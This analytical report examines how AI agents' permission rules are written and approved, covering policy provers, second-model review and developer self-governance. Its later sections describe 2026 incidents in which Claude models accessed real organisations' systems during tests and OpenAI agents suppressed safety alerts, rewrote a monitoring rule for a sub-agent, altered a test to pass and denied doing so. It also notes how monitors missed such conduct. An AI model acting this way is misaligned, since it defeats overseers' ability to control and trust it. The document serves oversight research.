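Letting an agent tighten its own rules guarantees very little about the actions its inherited rules allow. If those rules allow it to delete the customer's records, only the agent's own restraint protects them, and an attacker can remove that restraint. Rules that depend on local knowledge have the same problem. The agent may be the first to know which folder matters, but its rule about the folder isn't guaranteed to hold until someone else makes it binding.

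One way round this is to divide the inherited rules into a general part and a local part. Sistla and colleagues used a single policy for every task in their tests and changed only the initial labels marking which resources were sensitive. An outside body could write such a general policy without knowing the project, and the deployer could supply the labels. The labels matter as much as the policy, though, since a sensitive file marked as public loses its protection. An agent could safely propose stricter labels as it works, but if it could also loosen them, it would be changing `A`.

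A deployer who is unsure what situations the agent will face has reason to keep `A`, the set of permitted actions, small. The agent will then sometimes need an action outside `A`, and because its own rules can't permit one, it has to ask.

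## Who should approve a looser rule

Suppose a coding agent revises a project's documentation and tries to upload the result to GitHub. The deployer's rules let it read from GitHub but not write there, because nobody foresaw that the task would end with an upload. The agent knows exactly which request failed, so it is well placed to draft a rule that would allow it. If the agent could also approve the draft, the deployer's rules would no longer limit it, so a person, another model or a program that checks the draft has to make that decision.

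A slow approver can make an agent less safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two modes that OpenAI's Codex used to offer. In the default mode, the agent had to stop for permission before acting outside its sandbox, often just to make a routine network call or run a short script. Frustrated users switched to Full Access mode, in which the environment enforces no rules.

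### Publishing a rule and influencing one

Lee and Lee want agents to be subject to policy but never to write it. They distinguish between an agent that publishes a rule change itself and one that influences the people who publish it.

Software can close the publishing channel if the four assumptions behind Lee and Lee's formal result hold. Lee and Lee used twelve negotiations to test one of these assumptions, that every contract uses the policy the data's owner has stored. In four of the negotiations, the customer's side asked for wider permissions than the owner had offered, and each time the returned contract contained the owner's stored policy.

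They did not attack the other three assumptions, one of which is that an agent cannot obtain a certificate of approval. An agent might well obtain one, since OpenAI's agents did something similar in the July 2026 incident, when they exploited a flaw in a package server to turn a forged administrator token into a valid one.

The influence channel stays open because the agent writes the text that people approve. To find out how much a draft could change, Lee and Lee made 90 separate edits to a contract for sharing certificates of origin. A program worked out which requests the contract allowed before and after each edit, for every combination of seven requesters, eight purposes and 6,152 ways of asking for data:

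`7 × 8 × (2 + 6 × 1,025) = 344,512 requests`

Two of the actions in the contract disclose a fixed amount. The other six can each apply to any of 1,025 selections of fields.

Of the 90 edits, 75 changed who could see what or weakened a duty, such as the duty to mask names. Lee and Lee designed the edits to test loosening, so the result does not show how often such changes would appear in real drafts.

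They then tried an automatic check that compares each draft with the current policy. It looks for six kinds of change, such as a new permission, a wider limit or the removal of a prohibition. In their design, two people examine each flagged draft, and the other drafts get an ordinary human review. The table shows how many of the 75 harmful edits the check failed to flag.

| What the edit changed | Edits with an effect | Missed, conditions as worded | Missed, if any loosening counts |
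|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | 69 | 33 | 0 |
| Data labels only | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The 33 text edits were missed because the conditions were worded narrowly. One condition covered removing a prohibition, but 18 of the edits kept a prohibition and applied it to fewer requesters, actions, purposes or fields. Another ten switched off a duty or reduced its scope.

Requiring review for any loosening caught all 69. It also flagged the 15 text edits that had no effect, some of which widened a limit that a tighter one elsewhere made irrelevant, so this stricter check flagged every text edit in the experiment. The 90 edits included no ordinary, harmless drafts, so nobody knows how much extra work the check would cause in practice.

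### Relabelling the data

The six edits to data labels passed even the stricter check. One of them reclassified the consignee as a public trade fact, as in Lee and Lee's earlier example. The masking rule still ran, but on two fields instead of three. The contract allowed 80 requests it had previously denied, 64 from the customer's main agent and 16 from a sub-agent.

The check missed these edits because it covered only the policy, which had not changed, so reading the policy more carefully would not have helped. Lee and Lee propose flagging every change to a label, in either direction, which caught all six edits. They also propose keeping the labels in a central registry, which they have not yet built.

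The remedy creates more work for people. In an earlier set of 380 drafts, it raised the share needing the more careful human review from 36.8% to 71.1%. The drafts added to that review included all 30 in which an agent had proposed a stricter label.

### How many approvers

Lee and Lee estimate the number of approvers a central office would need from the rate at which drafts arrive. The queue stays under control if

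`N × λ × [π + (1 − π) × e] ≤ K × C`

where `N` companies each submit `λ` drafts in a period, `π` is the share that are first publications (which always get the more careful review), `e` is the share of the remaining drafts that the check flags, and `K` approvers can each handle `C` reviews. Lee and Lee set `C` at 20 and `e` at 0.71. If 500 companies each submit 0.6 drafts and 30% of these are first publications, 239 drafts need careful review, which takes 12 approvers.

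Lee and Lee's overall estimate of one approver for every 20 to 138 companies may be too pessimistic, because about three quarters of the drafts behind the 0.71 were attacks. They project that the check would flag only 2.8% of drafts if 99% were harmless and few of those changed a label. By the same formula, one approver could then serve up to about 1,300 companies, but the formula leaves out the ordinary reviews of unflagged drafts.

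Letting each company approve its own policies helps only if few drafts touch labels or shared definitions, since those drafts still go to the central office. About a third of the drafts in the earlier set did. At that rate, three central approvers could serve 292 companies, compared with 100 to 250 if they handled every draft.

An attacker could also stall approvals by flooding the queue with harmless drafts. In the simulation, approvers handled 7,116 normal drafts when each company had a quota, up from 3,340 without quotas. But Lee and Lee did not test whether a person who reads a flagged draft notices what is wrong with it.

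### When approved text and enforcement differ

Even an attentive approver can misjudge a rule if they don't know how software will enforce it. Lee and Lee's masking software, for example, masked names in the specified fields but not in free text. An approver who accepts the rule "mask all identities" could reasonably but wrongly assume that it covers a name in the remarks box.

A duty that exists only in the prompt can fail even when the model tries to comply. In one set of Lee and Lee's trials, 27 of the 52 answers that revealed a protected name were refusals that quoted it.

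### Proving what a draft would add

NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, software for running agents in sandboxes, denies access by default and enforces its policy outside the agent's process. *Use Policy Advisor*, NVIDIA's guide to an optional OpenShell feature, explains how an agent can ask for more access. When OpenShell blocks a web request, it gives the agent details such as the program, the address and the type of request. The agent then drafts a rule, such as one that lets one program upload files to the documentation folder of one repository. A developer outside the sandbox approves the draft or rejects it with a reason, for example that the rule should cover only one folder. After a rejection, the agent can try again.

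The developer is supposed to judge the rule itself and treat the agent's explanation as background. That is hard when the rule is a block of configuration code, and OpenShell's developers point out that a confused or compromised agent can understate what its draft would allow. They therefore built a policy prover, which compares the current policy with the policy that accepting the draft would create.

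A comparison of this kind turns both policies into logical formulas. A program called a solver then looks for a request `x` such that

`the new policy allows x AND the old policy forbids x`

If the solver finds an action that the draft allows and the current rule forbids, the reviewer gets a concrete example of what the draft would add. If it proves that no such action exists, the draft loosens nothing that the formulas describe. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, relates the approach to earlier proofs about access policies at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

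A proof covers every input the formulas can describe, while ordinary tests cover only the requests somebody thought to try. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which introduces a similar tool, warns that an agent may fit its policy to the existing tests and then fail badly on other inputs.

The policy language affects whether this works, because in some languages no program can settle every such comparison. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) gives reliable comparison as one reason for adopting Cedar, a language from AWS. AWS provides tools that check whether a change to a Cedar policy grants new permissions or accidentally denies all access. A separate AWS service for agents uses a language model to draft Cedar policies from plain English and automated reasoning to check them.

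### Approval without a person

A draft that unblocks an agent nearly always loosens something, so a rule that sent every loosening to a person would save little time. A developer on the project, zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, proposed a narrower test in May 2026. The prover asks four questions about each draft:

- Would the agent reach the special network addresses where cloud platforms hand out credentials?
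- Would a program whose traffic OpenShell cannot inspect, such as `ssh`, reach a site for which the agent has a credential?
- Would a program be able to use a credential somewhere it could not before?
- Would a program that already had such access be able to make a new type of request, such as an upload?

If any answer is yes, the draft goes to a person. If every answer is no, OpenShell can approve the draft in about a second, but only if someone has turned on automatic approval.

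In zredlined's demonstration, the software approved a request to read a public file but held back a request to upload a file to GitHub because the upload needed a credential. A script then approved the upload in place of a person, so the demonstration's total time of 74 seconds doesn't show how long a careful reviewer would need. An earlier demonstration by zredlined (2026) took about two minutes and required a developer to approve every draft.

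Faster approval also makes it practical to start with fewer permissions. The same proposal changed OpenShell's default GitHub access from read-write to read-only, because an agent that needs to write can now request that access.

### What the proof leaves out

The proposal describes a draft that raises no findings as "provably safe under the model", but the four questions, as worded, leave a large gap. A rule that lets the agent send files to an unfamiliar website would get a "no" on all four if the agent had no credential for that site, even though that rule is all an attacker would need to steal the files.

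OpenShell's developers have explored a stronger test, in which the solver compares the draft with a maximum policy that a security team has approved. If the draft exceeds the maximum, the solver returns an example of the excess, such as permission to post to a repository's administration page. The maximum serves the same purpose as the set `A` of actions that a deployer allows. Whoever writes it in effect approves every draft that fits inside it.

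The formulas also simplify the real system. The May version recorded whether the agent had a credential for a site but not what the credential allowed, so it treated a read-only token and an administrator's token the same. In a trial of the maximum policy, OpenShell's developers listed features that the prover could not yet handle, including controls on many of the tools agents use and rules that override permissions. The trial version did not approve drafts that depended on these features.

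OpenShell also rejects any draft whose rule name begins with a prefix reserved for service providers' rules. Without that ban, an agent could use such a name to attach its addition to a provider's rule, and the prover would not check the addition separately.

An error in translating a policy into a formula can make a proof worthless without anyone noticing. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, warns that testing often misses such errors in tools for analysing Cedar, and presents a framework for proving the tools correct.

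A solver that compares only the old and new policy texts would miss the relabelled consignee, because the texts are identical. It could detect the change if both formulas included the labels. Lee and Lee's program detected all six label edits because it compared the requests that the whole system allowed.

The prover also examines only what each individual request may do, so it can miss harm that comes from a series of permitted requests. Lee and Lee admit that their design has the same weakness. AWS has released Dogwood, which extends Cedar to sequences of tool calls, but InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS offers its current interpreter for experiments only, and that such policies are useless without a trustworthy log of past events.

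Even a perfect proof can establish only that a draft adds the power to upload files to GitHub, not whether the agent should have it. An upload may be normal for an agent that publishes software and suspicious for one that only analyses data, and the formulas don't include the task's purpose. OpenShell's developers therefore had the prover report what changed without grading how serious it is.

### Approval by a second model

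A language model can consider the purpose of the task. OpenShell's developers planned for either a person or a reviewing agent to judge the prover's findings. In August 2026, OpenShell's research team published a prototype in which AI approves policy changes for agents on long tasks.

OpenAI already does this in Codex's Auto-review mode, where a separate agent decides whether the coding agent may act outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the results inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The coding agent then found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Trębacz and colleagues report about 200 times fewer stops for human approval than in the manual mode.

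An approval rate of 99% could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that the reviewer was too lenient. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer performed well on tests with dangerous actions and catches many of the actions that people would want stopped, which implies that it misses some. Auto-review judges single actions, and a mistake in approving a standing rule would do more damage because the rule would allow every later request of the same kind.

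A second model is also not fully independent, because a planted instruction can mislead both models if both read it. The prover's findings give the reviewer some protection because the agent cannot rewrite them, but they do not help if the planted text gives a false, convincing reason for granting a permission.

People are not fully independent either when they have only the agent's explanation to rely on. In Yan's study, participants personally approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

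| Approver | Independence from the agent | Speed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | High, unless the person relies on the agent's account | Slow when many drafts arrive | Harmful changes that look routine, especially when tired |
| Second model | Low if an attacker can reach what both models read | No wait for a person | Planted text and convincing false reasons |
| Proof | High, because explanations cannot sway it | About a second in OpenShell | Anything outside its formulas, including whether the task needs the permission |

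A proof is probably enough to approve a permission that stays within a maximum policy and allows only actions that are easy to undo. A second model can handle many of the drafts that a proof cannot settle, as long as it receives the proof's findings and can escalate doubtful cases. A person should decide whether to approve any permission that would allow something irreversible. Those cases should be rare enough to get proper attention.

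Someone also has to write the maximum policy, label the data and choose whether to allow automatic approval. In OpenShell, a program called the gateway manages all the sandboxes, and its operator can make that last choice for all of them at once, overriding any sandbox's own setting. These decisions come up much less often than requests from agents, so an organisation can have several people review them. They also deserve more care than any single draft, because an error in the maximum policy or a label can lead to the approval of every later draft that depends on it.

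## Whether developers can set the limits on their own agents

Companies that build agents often run them too. When OpenAI's agents do engineering work inside OpenAI, or Anthropic tests a new model, one company designs the agent, deploys it and decides what it may do. The company can also loosen those limits without asking anyone else. Critics object that this makes the company the judge of its own case. Developers can reply that nobody else knows enough to set the limits.

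After Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real systems during tests, it searched about 481 million transcripts, reran models from chosen points in the incidents and examined their internal activations. An outsider would have struggled to do this. Much of the material also has to stay private. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

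A developer can also act immediately. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It later asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. The first agreement for that work lasts eight weeks.

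A developer that runs its own agent is also the obvious party to hold responsible for it. Under Arora and colleagues' Agentic Delegation Policy, the team that builds an agent likewise commits to limits before deployment.

Critics point to commercial pressure, since a company may lose money by delaying a release or admitting a fault. They also complain that developers disclose little about their testing and find their mistakes late. The incidents of 2026 support the complaint about late discovery. They provide less evidence about commercial pressure, which neither company identified as a cause in its account.

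### Tests that reached the internet

Anthropic's incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30 and later found a fourth.

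The limit was badly enforced because the isolation that should have kept the models off the internet was missing. It was also badly written. "You have no internet access" describes the environment but doesn't forbid anything, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, so the models had no limit on scope to override. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

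Better wording might not have been enough for every model, though. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 was harder to deter, stopping only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of the task, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

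Anthropic's first explanation was too favorable to its models. In July the company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Critics can point out that Anthropic initially misjudged its own case, though defenders can respond that it published the correction itself.

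Anthropic discovered the incidents late. The fourth incident dates from January and the earliest of the other three from April, but Anthropic did not start looking until July, after OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering records for METR, so the outside review was useful before METR had assessed anything.

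Bringing in an outside company did not prevent the error. Irregular built the test environments, and Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions.

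### Instructions taken as permission

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the system that watches for misbehaviour. The incidents arose in ordinary engineering work. They took place on October 3 and October 6, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an AFP story in The Korea Times.

The first case comes from *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026). A researcher told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything in Slack, the company's chat application, while it gathered employees' feedback. The agent first decided, correctly, that the instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts. It then changed its mind and had a sub-agent suppress them. The monitor kept recording problems, but no person received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent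 no messages.

The researcher could have mentioned alerts in the instruction, but that is a lot to expect of a routine request, and the agent had initially understood the instruction. The agent overrode the most important limit, the requirement to keep the alerts working, and OpenAI had not enforced that requirement well enough to prevent this.

In the second case, another agent had clearly told an agent running on GPT-6 Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the work to a sub-agent, it changed the requirement to monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. Both agents treated the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. When the user asked, Astra denied removing the monitor.

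Here the original rule was well written, but the agent overrode it by rewriting it for the sub-agent. Enforcement failed too, since a rule that binds sub-agents should not depend on how the parent agent words its instructions. ActPlane avoids this weakness because its sub-agents inherit their rules from the kernel. The altered test is also a real case of the danger that Gertler and colleagues imagined, in which an agent changes the standard so that its work passes.

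OpenAI had seen several other cases in which an agent launched software with monitoring switched off, and it admitted a gap in enforcement. It already required all internal use of Codex to go through Auto-review, whose reviewing agent was supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, but nothing automatically stopped either run. By the time of its report, OpenAI had given the reviewing agent specific instructions about monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case (a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate) for every category of work its agents launch, and to shut down any work that falls short.

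The company could not say whether the agents had failed to understand why monitoring matters or tended to evade it. Clearer instructions might help in the first case, but an agent that tends to evade monitoring needs limits it cannot alter.

An outside author would probably have written much the same rule for Astra as OpenAI's agent did. The October cases therefore support enforcing rules outside the agent, and having someone independent check that enforcement, more than they support having an outsider draft the rules. The check also has to be independent of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the model was in a simulation.

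### What developers disclose

Both companies voluntarily published detailed accounts of these failures, which is unusual among agent developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025.

| What the public record contained | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
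| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| A safety document specific to the agent | 4 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The three agents with documented third-party testing were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Other companies sometimes mention a test without giving enough detail to judge it. HubSpot, for example, reports that a security firm tested its Breeze agents but doesn't describe the methods or results.

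These figures measure disclosure, and as Arora and colleagues also point out, a company may test its agents thoroughly without publishing anything. Staufer and colleagues asked the companies to correct the entries, but only 23% responded at all, and they made substantive comments on just four agents. Some of the gaps may therefore reflect a lack of cooperation as much as a lack of testing.

The low number of agent-specific documents matters most for a harness. Many developers build on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and can cite that company's tests of the model, but those tests do not cover the developer's harness. An outsider who wants to know whether the harness's limits work usually has only the developer's word.

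More agents had published capability results than safety results. This fits the complaint about commercial pressure, since good capability scores help sell a product. Staufer and colleagues call the gap a weaker form of "safety-washing" and suggest that voluntary reporting is not enough.

### What the law assigns to whom

The EU's AI Act leaves most of the design of human oversight to the developer, which it calls the provider. Article 14 requires that people can oversee any high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system before selling it, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider of a recruitment agent might build in a step that holds every rejection until a person approves it, and tell employers to assign a trained recruiter to that step.

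The provider identifies the measures in either case. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people, and it may add limits of its own. A deployer can also legally become the provider. If an employer starts screening job applicants with a general-purpose agent that was not sold for high-risk work, it takes on the provider's duties, which it may be poorly placed to fulfil. Staufer and colleagues point out that a business which configures an agent on someone else's platform cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour, and the platform's operator cannot foresee every use.

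These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Some developers have work to do before then. Article 14 also requires, where appropriate, that the person overseeing the system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Staufer and colleagues found four agents that act autonomously but have no documented way to stop them, though the requirement would cover these agents only in high-risk uses.

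The provider will draft the constraints and, for most of the listed uses, will also assess its own compliance. European standards bodies are writing technical standards, and a provider that follows the official ones is presumed to comply. Liu's proposal for separate assurance of the harness would go further.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

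These powers give an outside body real authority over a developer, but they apply to the model, and a fault may lie in a harness that another company built. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, although the exemption for AI systems does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is therefore unclear how far the Act applies to a test that was meant to stay in a closed environment but did not.

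In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on voluntary standards for agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise and record their actions. This work could give developers and deployers a common way to express permissions, but it does not specify which permissions an agent should have.

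Anthropic and other American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. President Trump has urged the industry to police itself, according to The Korea Times.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a six-person team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Its members can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

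METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. Sizov (2026), in a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

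Some evidence suggests that this kind of check on redactions can work. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it could compare the public version with what the company had removed. It found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they no longer have to rely on Anthropic's alone.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

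Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. This bears directly on the question OpenAI could not answer in October. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

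Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. This removes one common source of bias, but METR still depends on the companies for access.

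Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. Because Anthropic has no veto, it cannot quietly suppress an unwelcome report, which answers part of the criticism but not the point about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those regulators can order a bank to change, while METR can only report what it finds.

### Who writes and who tests

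The embedded evaluators mostly examine rules and tests that the developer wrote. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said their role is to verify that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess models. OpenAI lets outside teams use their own methods but treats the results as a supplement to tests under its Preparedness Framework. Other outside parties have more influence over the rules.

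| Outside party | What it writes | What it tests | Its hold over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU lawmakers | General duties, such as human oversight | Nothing | Binding law |
| European Commission | Orders to reduce a particular risk | General-purpose models | Fines and market restrictions |
| NIST | Voluntary standards and guidance | Some models and agents | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Reports and advice | Models, safeguards and internal tests | Publicity |
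| Contractors such as Irregular | Test environments, including some of their limits | Models' abilities | A contract |
| Deployers | Permissions and approvals for their own systems | Whatever they choose | Their business |

Only the contractors and deployers write detailed constraints, each for its own test environments or systems. Nobody outside OpenAI drafted or approved the rule that its agents must not disable their monitor, or could have stopped the company from relaxing it.

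That rule would suit outside approval. Judging it requires little knowledge of any particular project, it should rarely need to change, and a developer in a hurry might be tempted to make exceptions. The company could still draft the rule and build the software that enforces it. An evaluator already working inside the company could approve any exceptions and test whether sub-agents inherit the rule. For now, an evaluator who finds such a rule missing or unenforced can get it fixed only by persuading the company or by publishing the fault.
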